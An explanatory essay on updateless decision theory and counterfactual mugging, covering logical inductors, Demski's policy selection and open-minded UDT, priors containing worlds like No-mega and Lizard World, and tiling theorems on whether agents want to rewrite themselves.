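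Slepnev's algorithm had to be given even odds for the digit, whereas an inductor learns them. It also learns to make the prices of "even" and "odd" add up to $1 before the prover has proved or disproved either. But these guarantees are about the long run. They set no deadline for the prices to become sensible, and they don't cover any single digit. *Logical Induction* proves, for example, that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on the 23rd day, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one day of bad prices.

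Once the prover reaches the digit, the price of "odd" goes to $0 or $1. If the digit is even, an agent that calculates expected utility from the latest prices values paying Omega at −$100. It could try to work out what its prices imply if the digit is odd, but it would be assuming something it has already seen disproved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same authors, leaves open whether inductors have good beliefs about such impossible cases.

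### Why there is no prior to go back to

An ordinary Bayesian agent's beliefs are its prior updated on what it has observed, so it can always go back to that prior. Garrabrant points out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that a logical inductor's beliefs don't have this form. Its beliefs each day are prices set by that day's trading, by programs that have had longer to run and have gained or lost money on earlier theorems. No single probability distribution yields each day's prices when updated on that day's theorems.

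The first day's prices won't work either. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, they reflect hardly any trading and are zero for all but finitely many statements. They are also arbitrary, since changing them doesn't affect whether the market is a logical inductor. The prices the inductor would reach after running forever do form a proper probability distribution, but that distribution assigns probability 1 to the true value of every digit of pi, so it is useless for an agent that wants to act as if it didn't know one.

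Logical inductors have a good deal of trust in their own future beliefs. An early price is close to what the inductor expects the later price to be on average, so it doesn't expect to err in either direction. When the claim about the digit is priced at 50 cents, the inductor can be confident that the price will later move to $0 or $1 and be right. An agent at the early stage would therefore accept its later self's belief about the digit and object only to its later self's decision to keep the $100.

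Garrabrant's universal inductors were an attempt to provide a real prior. A universal inductor is given no theorems, and its beliefs form a probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning it on the theorems of arithmetic produces something that behaves like a logical inductor for arithmetic. But Garrabrant had found that a powerful enough predictor of this kind infers the true digit from the earlier ones, so its "prior" already contains information about the digit.

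Alex Appel worked out what such an agent does in the mugging. In his version, Omega asks for $1 if a distant binary digit of pi is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid on a 0. The agent has seen a long initial stretch of pi and gives probability p to the digit being 1. The policy of paying is then worth

2 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1

so the agent adopts it when p is above one third. Suppose the digit really is 1 and the agent is 99 per cent sure of this. Paying is worth $1.97, because the agent is almost certain that it will never have to hand over the dollar. If the digit is 0 and the agent is just as sure of that, paying is worth −$0.97 and it refuses. It ends up promising to pay only when it expects the promise to cost almost nothing, which is Dai's old plan of paying only on the digit that Omega rewards.

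This works if Omega correctly predicts the policy the agent has adopted. An Omega that tries to edit out the digit would have to change every trader that computes pi, including some that use algorithms nobody has discovered yet.

One commenter objected that a distant digit should be too hard to predict, since the mugging is meant to concern questions the agent can't answer in advance. Appel's agent uses beliefs that an inductor would reach only after running for unlimited time. With beliefs from a shorter run, the agent would have p at one half, value the policy at $0.50 and pay. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on how long the inductor has run when the agent chooses.

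### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles* shows that more learning won't make an agent that refuses to pay start paying. Its first obstacle concerns a simpler choice between taking $5 and taking $10. The agent uses the inductor's prices to compare the expected utility of each act, conditional on performing it. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would earn nothing. If the agent takes the $5, the market cancels all bets about the $10, so the trader never loses. The price stays wrong and the agent takes the $5 forever, much as an agent misled by a spurious proof does.

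The usual remedy is exploration. Whenever the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls below some small threshold, the agent takes the $10, and likewise for the $5. False bets about a neglected act then lose money. But exploration causes a problem when the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice. Suppose the agent receives the sum it takes plus $100 times the inductor's probability that it will take the $5. Always taking the $5 would earn $105, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction on those rounds is the same whichever sum the agent takes. Taking the $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent settles on it and loses the extra $100.

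To get rid of this problem, Garrabrant gives the predictor its own, far more powerful inductor, which can tell when the agent will explore. He then adds a bit, b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b when it acts, but the predictor doesn't find out until much later. (The bits aren't digits of pi. They are extra statements that arithmetic leaves open, and a random process decides each one.) Garrabrant also stipulates that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if it were told a false value of b. The agent's utility is

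U = A + b × $100 × Q(A = $5 given b = 0)

where A is the sum it takes and Q is the predictor's probability. The post divides everything by 1,000 to keep utilities between 0 and 1, which makes no difference to the choice. If the predictor is right about the agent, the four possible policies earn the following:

| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
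| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take $10 if b = 0 and $5 if b = 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

The third policy is equivalent to paying Omega. When b is 0, the agent gives up $5 for the sake of $100 that it could have received only if b had been 1. If the agent didn't know b either, it would learn to take the $5, a policy worth $55 on average.

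An agent that knows b settles on always taking the $10. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0, which its present choice doesn't affect, so the $10 is better by $5. When b is 0, the reward is multiplied by zero, and the $10 is again better by $5. Exploration confirms this, because each time the agent tries the $5, it earns $5 less than it would have with the $10, and traders who bet on the $10 are right. The agent's beliefs about its options are all correct, but it still earns $47.50 less per round than an agent with the third policy.

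Garrabrant thinks the problem looks contrived but comes up all the time, for example when someone with nothing to hide stays silent so they can keep a secret later. He is more worried about stability, because before the agent learns b, it can foresee that it will take the $10 either way, and it would like to commit to taking the $5 if b is 0. An updateless Bayesian would choose the third policy using its prior, but Garrabrant knew of no way to give an inductor the same ability.

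### Averaging over many digits

Demski's first answer, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (May 2017), replaces the missing prior with a long list of similar problems. He assumes the agent can already reliably work out what it would have earned with a different strategy, so the only remaining question is how to use that information.

The agent has a finite set of strategies and faces the problems in order. Before each problem, it works out the average each strategy would have earned so far. It switches to the strategy with the highest average only if that average is ahead of its current strategy's by more than a fixed margin. The margin prevents small fluctuations from making it switch forever.

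Suppose Omega plays Nesov's game with the decimal digits of pi. The first ten are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven are odd and three are even, so an agent that always pays would have received $70,000 and handed over $300, an average gain of $6,970 per digit. If odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, as they seem to be, the average tends to $4,950. An agent that always refuses gets nothing, so the averaging agent eventually pays, including when it knows the digit is even.

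Demski proved that the agent's average ends up within the margin of the best strategy's. The proof requires each strategy's average to converge and the effects of early mistakes to fade. If an early decision has permanent effects, the agent doesn't consider those effects when making it.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which problems are on the list. Demski points out that if the list contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse. Yet when Omega asks about a particular even digit, the agent is in the same situation whichever list it uses. The list has the same role as a prior in UDT, because it determines which possibilities the agent should prepare for. Demski suggests using the broader list unless there is a reason not to, but he doesn't expect anyone to find a list that suits every problem.

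A commenter described the method as introducing artificial uncertainty about mathematics. Demski thought it was more like pretending not to know which problem on the list you are facing. This is close to Nesov's idea of treating the digit's position as random, and it raises the same doubt, since the agent pays only because other digits could have come up.

### Choosing a policy early

By December 2017 Demski had a method that needs no averaging over other problems. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses two stages of the same inductor. Let Pₙ stand for its prices after n steps, and let f be a function that grows more slowly than n. The agent acts as follows:

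1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. It considers various policies. Each is a program that takes the later prices, Pₙ, as its input and returns an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate the expected utility of adopting each policy, and picks the best.
4. It runs the inductor for the full n steps and gives the resulting prices to the chosen policy, which determines the act.

Suppose the mugging uses a digit that the inductor can compute in n steps but not in f(n). If the early prices give each parity a probability of one half and correctly represent Omega's offer, the policy "pay when asked" has an expected value of $4,950, while "check the digit in the later prices and refuse if it is even" has an expected value of $0. The agent therefore adopts the first policy and pays the $100 even after the later prices show that the digit is even.

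The agent doesn't have to be completely ignorant about the digit at the early stage. Since the break-even probability is only 1 in 101, an early hint that the digit is even would have to be very strong to stop the agent from paying.

In a straight bet, the same early prices favour looking up the digit before betting, as Slepnev wanted. A commenter under *Two types of updatelessness* also hoped that running an inductor briefly, then a successor program, would handle both the mugging and the straight bet. In Garrabrant's problem, an agent that chooses its policy before b enters its market would take $5 if b is 0 and $10 if b is 1.

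With this method, the agent also doesn't have to ask what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true. When it compares policies, it doesn't yet know that the digit is even, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities, just as Omega can if it predicts early. Demski concludes more generally that a decision problem looks different at each level of computing power, and that an early view can have most of the properties people want from counterfactuals. He doesn't think any one of these views is the correct one.

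A few technical conditions keep the early estimates reasonable. The early stage has to assign probabilities to statements that mention the much larger number n, so Demski allows the traders more running time than usual. The agent sometimes tries policies unpredictably to learn how well they perform. The set of policies also has to grow slowly, because the highest of many rough estimates tends to be too high, and traders need time to find and correct such errors before the agent relies on them.

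Policy selection also handles a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that chooses late can simulate the predictor, work out what is in the box, and take both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy after fewer steps than the predictor runs, the predictor can foresee the choice. The agent's best policy is then to take one box, which will contain the money.

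In the terms of Demski's *Two types of updatelessness*, the Newcomb variant is an all-upside problem and the mugging is a mixed-upside one. Policy selection treats them alike, but they give very different evidence about whether the agent chose at the right time. An agent that chooses too late in the Newcomb variant finds an empty box, so it has lost money by its own current standards. In a single mugging with an even digit, choosing too late leaves the agent $100 better off, and only someone who still gives weight to the odd digit will call that a mistake.

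### How early is early enough

The method gives no rule for choosing f. Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the inductor needs 500 steps to compute the digit. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps. By then it knows that the digit is even, so it refuses. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the agent chooses after about 20 steps, when the digit is still unknown, and it can adopt a policy of paying. But its beliefs about Omega, money and its own policies also come from those 20 steps.

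Early beliefs can be very wrong. The agent might think that Omega rewards refusers just as often as payers, or that some absurd policy has an enormous payoff. The theorems about inductors don't rule this out, since they hold only in the long run. An inductor could have useless prices at step 23 and still be a logical inductor. With the logarithmic rule, rounded down, the agent would use those prices to choose its policy for every n from 2²³ to 2²⁴ − 1, which is more than eight million decisions.

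Demski regards this as a real trade-off. A slower f makes the agent pay in muggings with easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to adopt sensible policies and has to take wilder possibilities seriously. He called policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew. He said he would be surprised if there were a principled way to find the right moment, but also if there were nothing formal to say about it.

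One commenter suggested using a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the stage at f(n). This gives the second choice of policy better supervision, but the first choice rests on even cruder beliefs, and the agent still needs an f. Another suggestion in the comments was instead to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An AI that is too updateless may give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that isn't updateless enough may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

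Slowing f down doesn't always help. In one of Demski's examples, a programmer runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent finds planting them a nuisance but would prefer it to not existing. It will adopt the policy of planting flowers only if it chooses before it knows that it exists. If its theorem prover starts with axioms about the agent or with sensory data, the agent may infer that it exists before it can choose a policy.

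In another, called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as exploration. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing is disastrous. Once its early prices are accurate enough to reflect this proof, it will cross only when it explores, and then the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing is disastrous, crossing is disastrous. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is disastrous, so it won't cross except when it explores. However slowly f grows, the early stage will eventually be advanced enough to find this argument. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail but was fairly sure that policy selection fails here.

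Demski also doubted whether the agent would stay content with its policy. Once it has chosen, it can't reconsider, even if more thought would show that it chose badly. The policy might be clever enough to work out what better policies would do and copy them, but nothing guarantees this. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, and he didn't expect policy selection to lead to one.

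### Giving the earlier stage time to think

An inductor's early beliefs are a finite list of prices, so a later self may need to consult them about a question the list doesn't cover. In later work on updateless agents, Appel proposed replacing the list with an algorithm that can answer any question, and running it for a time proportional to the question's length.

This rule separates hard questions from easy ones. A number in the trillions is only 13 figures long, so if Omega asks about the trillionth digit of pi, the early stage gets very little time. It can't compute the digit, so the agent pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the early stage only has to read the last figure, and the agent keeps its money. Appel thought any stricter limit would be unfair, because the agent would hardly have time to understand the question.

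However, the result depends on how Omega writes the number. If Omega expresses "the billionth digit" as a string of a billion ones, the question is so long that the agent has time to compute the digit, and it refuses to pay. Appel presents this dependence on length as a convenient feature, but it also lets Omega change the agent's answer by rewording the same offer.

Building such an inductor is difficult because traders may have to bet on infinitely many statements, whose prices all depend on one another. Appel pictures a hotel where statements of length k have rooms on floor k. A trader on that floor can look only at prices from the same floor or below, and from the same day or earlier. It carries any money it hasn't spent or left behind up to the next floor. The algorithm then has to solve only a finite number of equations to find any one price, and no trader can overspend. Appel didn't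 get the full updateless agent to behave well with beliefs of this kind, and reported getting lost in technical details.

One commenter thought the agent's decision should depend on whether it trusts that Omega hadn't already done the calculation when it committed to the offer, and that Omega really would have paid. On this view, the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant. If that is right, the agent should choose its policy from a state of knowledge no later than Omega's at the moment of commitment, which the agent can't identify from its own computing time alone.

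## Which prior the agent should be held to

An updateless agent chooses its policy from an early state of belief, before it knows how the coin fell or what the digit is. It also hasn't ruled out many other possibilities, and in some of these, people who refuse to pay may be rewarded. Whether the agent pays Omega therefore depends on what else its prior contains.

### No-mega

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, who is as honest and reliable as Omega. No-mega explains Omega's game to you and predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

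The commenter then imagines a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before you open the box, you can commit yourself to a policy. Paying is worth $4,950 if Omega comes out and nothing if No-mega does, while refusing is worth $10,000 with No-mega and nothing with Omega. So paying is the better policy when

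(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000

which holds when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. A commenter who worked out the threshold in the thread got 9/29, about 0.31, by using a reward only ten times as large as the payment. This commenter concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT pays are "incomplete and misleading".

Nobody has evidence of either Omega or No-mega. Suppose that at the start the agent gives probability a to meeting Omega and b to meeting No-mega. Paying is worth a × $4,950 and refusing is worth b × $10,000. The agent should refuse if it thinks No-mega is more than about half as likely as Omega, however unlikely both are.

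Another commenter suggested a MetaOmega, who gives $10,000 to exactly the people No-mega wouldn't reward. The two cancel out, so that only Omega's offer matters, but only if the prior makes MetaOmega and No-mega equally likely.

Nesov answered that you commit to paying only in the exact situation he described, which includes Omega, and not to paying anyone who asks. Someone else added that once Omega is standing in front of you, its probability is about 1, while No-mega's is still close to zero.

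A critic objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to revise its probabilities when Omega turns up. The agent learns at the same meeting that Omega exists and that the coin fell tails. If it updates on both facts, paying just loses $100, and if it updates on neither, No-mega is still a possibility. The familiar figure of $4,950 comes from an agent that updates on Omega's existence but not on the coin flip, and it isn't obvious why the two should be treated differently.

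One reply was that meeting Omega is much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega secretly watches. That is true, but No-mega can also turn up alone and reward people for how they would have treated an Omega they never met.

We can avoid the difficulty by treating Nesov's description as a statement of the prior itself, in which Omega certainly exists and the coin is fair. Demski points out that this takes some work, because in the story the coin has already come up tails, and we have to construct an earlier state of belief in which it might have come up heads. He thinks how to get from a story to a suitable prior is an important question in its own right.

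### The same coin every week

Demski takes up this question in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which begins with a repeated version of the mugging. You pay Omega $100, and a week later it comes back with the same offer, based on the same coin toss, and tells you it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week, and would have given you $10,000 each week for which it predicted that you would pay on tails.

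By the original odds, paying is worth $4,950 a week, so always paying is a better policy than never paying. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same however much you have, and that later weeks count for less, which keeps the total finite. UDT therefore pays forever. By the hundredth week you have handed over $10,000, and Demski suspects that many people who were happy to pay at first will feel foolish. Demski asks anyone who doesn't to imagine that Omega uses the same binary digit of pi every week instead of a coin.

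The example doesn't give someone who refuses to pay any new argument, since a single mugging with a weekly instalment would have the same structure. Demski later accepted that it persuades only people who already share the intuition. His next example is a bigger problem for someone content to pay forever.

### Lizard World

Suppose your prior gave you equal chances of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. You find yourself on Earth, and Omega asks you for $100.

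If the lizards' reward is R, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R, so UDT refuses whenever R is more than $4,950. It refuses even on Earth, where there are no lizards, no matter how much evidence it collects that it is on Earth.

Making Lizard World less probable only raises the reward the lizards have to offer. At a probability of one in a million, that reward is about $4.95 billion. An agent can safely ignore Lizard World below some probability if its utility has an upper limit, but not otherwise.

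An agent that has to learn about its surroundings needs a broad prior. Demski's example is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. Many of these worlds are strange. An ordinary Bayesian agent stops caring about most of them once its observations rule them out. An updateless agent can learn that it isn't in Lizard World, but it still gives the lizards' reward full weight when it chooses what to do on Earth.

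The claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the prior outweighs the $4,950. Demski thinks this is a large assumption for an agent that started out knowing little and had to discover that it was in a counterfactual mugging.

The strange worlds might cancel out, as No-mega and MetaOmega might, because for every world that rewards refusing there could be another that rewards paying. When a commenter raised this, Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he doubted that everything would balance. He expected that an agent with a broad prior would often base its actions more on worlds it has ruled out than on what it knows about its own world, unless someone had designed the prior to prevent this.

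Updateful agents can have strange beliefs too. An agent might believe that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and nothing it sees in its lifetime will refute this. Demski agreed, but thought the problem was worse for UDT, because an updateless agent also has to worry about strange hypotheses that its observations have refuted, which an updateful agent can ignore.

### Two conditions for learning

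Demski proposes two conditions that an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what that prior would become if the agent updated on everything it observed up to week n.

**Learning-UDT** requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent must eventually satisfy every Pₙ at once, so they have to agree about what to do in the long run.

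**Eventual Learning** requires the agent to follow UDT at time t with the prior P at stage f(t), where f grows without limit. The agent can set aside what it has learned recently, but it eventually takes each fact into account. As with policy selection, somebody has to choose f.

Suppose f(t) is t/50, rounded down, and you learn at Omega's first visit that the coin fell tails. For the first 49 weeks you use P₀, which gives heads a probability of 1/2, so you pay a total of $4,900. From week 50 on you use P₁ or a later prior, which gives heads a probability of 0, so you refuse. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, you never stop paying, because the prior you use always dates from before the latest toss.

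Learning-UDT gives a different result when Omega keeps using the same coin. Paying every week is best under P₀ and refusing every week is best under P₁, so nothing the agent does can satisfy both. An agent can meet the condition only if its prior gives little or no weight to games like this, in which actions in one branch affect another branch forever.

| Omega's weekly game | UDT with the original prior | Eventual Learning, f(t) = t/50 | Learning-UDT |
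|---|---|---|---|
| Same coin or digit | Pays forever | Pays for 49 weeks, then refuses | Impossible to satisfy |
| New coin each week | Pays forever | Pays forever | Pays in the long run |

Eventual Learning on its own is a weak condition, because even an updateful agent, with f(t) = t, meets it. Demski wants an agent that learns more slowly and still pays when the coins are new, but he doesn't insist that rationality requires either condition. He uses them to show that applying UDT to a decision problem assumes the agent has learned which problem it is in, and that UDT can prevent the agent from acting on what it has learned. Nobody has shown which broad priors would let UDT satisfy the conditions, although Demski thinks Appel has made some progress.

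With a digit of pi, a natural time to stop paying is when you would have computed the digit if Omega had never come. Suppose that would have taken you 1,000 days. You would then have refused an offer on day 1,001, so perhaps you should stop paying on that day even if the offers began earlier. The commenter who suggested this noted that the case is complicated by Omega having already told you the digit.

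Another commenter proposed that an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about mathematics, so it would keep paying when the mugging uses a coin and eventually stop paying when it uses a digit. The commenter expects a formal version of this rule to imply something like Eventual Learning but hasn't proved it.

### Revising the prior

Demski took the term "open-minded" from *Open-minded updatelessness*, in which Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that was missing from its prior. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of the new possibility, then follows the policy that is best by that prior.

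Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she swerves while the other driver dares, and loses nothing if the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict her perfectly, so she plans to dare whatever she sees. He should foresee this and swerve.

Alice then sees him dare anyway, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy, meaning he would dare no matter what she would do. If the probability she should have given this at the start is c, the policy of daring is worth −10c and the policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 0.1, while a closed-minded Alice dares and crashes into him if he is crazy.

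The drawback is that a sane driver can exploit her. He can dare on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers, so that she swerves and loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid such exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They would rather the agent follow that policy and sometimes be exploited.

The same method applies to No-mega. An agent that hears of No-mega after resolving to pay Omega should ask how likely No-mega would have seemed at the start, and stop paying if No-mega would have seemed more than about half as likely as Omega. But the agent has no reason to revise its prior when it learns that the coin fell tails, because it had already considered that possibility. This kind of open-minded agent pays forever in Demski's weekly game.

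Demski also wants an agent to be able to revise its prior for other reasons. He imagines that we know exactly what humanity values and can build an AI that follows UDT, so we only have to choose its prior. A very broad prior would make it sacrifice things we care about to worlds we don't believe in. The natural choice is our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates and the AI could find out which was right, we would want it to update on the answer rather than keep compromising between the two forever.

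Slepnev couldn't see why this called for anything beyond ordinary UDT. Suppose an agent is unsure whether it should value rainbows or puppies, gives each a probability of one half, and will see decisive evidence. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are the right thing to value, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Under the prior, following the evidence is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while making rainbows regardless is worth only 50, so UDT follows the evidence.

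Demski replied that some hypotheses about value are "nosy neighbours", which also assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false. If the rainbow hypothesis counts rainbows in both worlds, making rainbows regardless of the evidence is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after it learns that puppies are what matters. He thought such hypotheses could make sense, since a utility function might, for example, assign value to statements of mathematics, but his argument didn't depend on this. Much of his point was that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning.

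He concludes that we are in much the same position as this AI, because we are still finding out which prior we endorse. But this doesn't tell an agent how to distinguish learning about the right prior from getting ordinary evidence. In the weekly mugging, someone who tires of paying could say they now endorse a prior in which tails was certain. One commenter doubted that any general method can tell safe updates from unsafe ones, since somebody could always set up a game in which the kind of update you thought was safe leaves you worse off.

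### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant and Appel suggested another way to limit the influence of unreal worlds. The agent chooses a policy by treating its hypotheses as parties to a bargain, instead of maximising expected utility under a fixed prior. The weight of each hypothesis then depends on what is at stake, and the two outcomes of a fair coin need not get equal weight.

In Demski's toy example, you start with $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, always about the same coin. Demski treats heads and tails as the two parties in Nash bargaining, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Demski assumes that each would have nothing without a deal.

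| Times you would pay | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is largest when you pay twice and then stop, whereas an agent that maximised expected money would pay all five times. They differ because an extra dollar counts for less towards the product in the richer branch. Before any payment the two branches are equally rich, so a dollar counts the same in each. After two payments, a dollar in the heads branch has 1.4 per cent of the combined weight. After three it has less than 0.7 per cent, below the break-even point of 1/101 (about 1 per cent).

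The result depends heavily on the assumption that both parties start from nothing. If there is no deal, you can refuse every request and keep your $500. Compared with that outcome, any payment leaves the tails branch worse off, so it would never agree to pay. Demski concedes that the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch, and that a single mugging would have to be part of some larger bargain. He calls the whole idea hand-wavy.

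It is attractive because it might explain why Lizard World shouldn't control what we do on Earth. A fair bargain might give very little to a hypothesis that requires concessions from every other world. Nobody has yet worked out a version of UDT that works this way.

### The wish to rewrite oneself

In Demski's post, an imaginary opponent defends strict updatelessness. The opponent says that UDT departs from what is best on Earth only when the prior contains a good reason to do so, and that learning in Demski's sense means ignoring good reasons. Demski answers that a reason from the prior is good only if the prior is good.

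The opponent also argues from reflective consistency that any agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. For example, before the toss, the agent with f(t) = t/50 can foresee that it will stop paying in week 50. By the odds it holds then, before the toss, each later payment is worth $4,950, so it would like to remove its future ability to stop. And if we keep UDT but choose a prior in which branches have only limited effects on each other, we are telling people to believe something about the world that may not be true.

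Demski conceded that nothing in reality forbids a weekly mugging or a Lizard World, but argued in his defence that UDT might want to rewrite itself too. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to remove it from its later self. Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, and he thought that an agent with a broad, foolish prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.

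A commenter went further and thought the conjecture was probably false. An agent's decision now and its decision later are separate events that may be correlated with different things. A person who programs an AI to take some action probably decides much as other people do, while the AI, facing the same choice a thousand years later, may decide much as other AIs do. The person may therefore not want to leave the choice to the AI. Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions, and that the ones needed to exclude this case seemed in the spirit of UDT.

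He soon began looking for such results and recruited help through a project described in *Seeking Collaborators*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) published what they believed to be the first tiling theorems for UDT, though they call the results sketches.

Their first theorem is about the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, in which the agent does what the rewritten agent would have done. If the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour always have the same expected utility, then the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

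The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self to work anything out. They therefore turn to Dai's original version, which chooses a response to one observation at a time.

An agent of that kind can fail to coordinate with itself, like the two copies in separate rooms, and might then want to rewrite itself to choose whole policies. The second theorem assumes that such cases don't occur, and under that assumption the agent doesn't want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

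A third theorem replaces this with several narrower assumptions. For example, each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also expect the responses its own calculation will pick for other observations to do at least as well as any it could name now.

According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the third theorem also requires the agent to be logically omniscient. If so, the theorem can't help with the mugging about pi. A logically omniscient agent knows every digit from the start, so when the digit is even, paying is already worth −$100 under its prior, and it never makes the commitment. The manuscript claims that an agent that learns by logical induction doesn't need to be omniscient, because its errors shrink to zero on average and its preference for rewriting itself shrinks with them. This result requires either other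 assumptions or an agent that explores.

These theorems address part of Demski's defence. Under the stated conditions, a UDT agent has no incentive to rewrite itself, while an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning does. But the theorems assess this incentive using whatever prior the agent has. An agent whose prior includes Lizard World would refuse to pay Omega on Earth and see no reason to change, so the theorems give no reason to think that its prior is a good one.

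Demski has kept working on the problem. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) follow up Garrabrant's idea for improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research programme MATS, describes a project on trust between updateful agents. The project uses one logical inductor to represent human intellectual progress and another to represent AI progress, and examines when the first should trust the second.

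### Taking the odds from the problem

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski tries to define more exactly what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. He treats a problem as a process that runs the agent's decision procedure and produces a world, possibly with some randomness. The problem is calibrated if the agent's probabilities match how often things happen when the process runs that agent's procedure.

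This gives an answer to the question about No-mega. The agent should use the odds of the process that put it in front of Omega. If the process always includes Omega and a fair coin, the average payer gains $4,950 and UDT gives the best results. If the process sometimes produces No-mega, the agent should weight that case by how often it happens. Demski suggested something similar in 2024, calling a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a series that comes up heads about half the time and has no pattern he could exploit. A refuser can still object that someone who has heard the result has no reason to care about the average.

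The digit of pi fits less well. If the process always uses the same digit, the parity is the same on every run, so a calibrated prior would assign that parity a probability of 1 and the agent would refuse whenever the digit is even. The odds are 50/50 only if the process picks from many digits, as in Nesov's version with a random position.

Demski acknowledges that UDT needs someone to supply the prior and calls this "a real cost". Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. He thinks one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is what the prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already include. He mentions that the agent could carry a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both, which would be a form of open-mindedness.

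### Soto's and Dai's doubts

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, argued against relying on updatelessness. He accepts that you should be updateless if you just want to maximise expected value according to your prior. But he objects that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments, especially when they deal with one another.

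An agent has to decide in advance which of its future actions may depend on which information. If it lets an action depend on what it learns, it can respond better to its situation, but others may exploit this, as the sane driver exploits Alice. Soto sees no rule for weighing this benefit against the risk that works whatever the agent believes, and agents with different priors will weigh them differently. Two drivers who each start out confident that the other will give way may both commit to daring, whatever they learn later.

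Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent still learns. It responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, which should protect it from being harmed by information. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can choose to let its actions depend on what it learns, but said that this choice still depends on its prior. He had seen no convincing argument that even very intelligent agents would have priors that let them coordinate.

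None of this gives someone facing Omega a reason to refuse to pay. The problem stipulates Omega's odds and method, and it includes no second agent to clash with. Soto's argument counts against the general recommendation to be updateless, which many people take from the mugging.

Dai himself has come to doubt UDT. In an online discussion, another researcher said Dai thought UDT had run into a series of problems on which nobody had made progress, and that it might have been the wrong approach entirely. Dai replied that this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". One of the problems is a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which two players who follow UDT cooperate, while a causal agent defects and does better than either of them.

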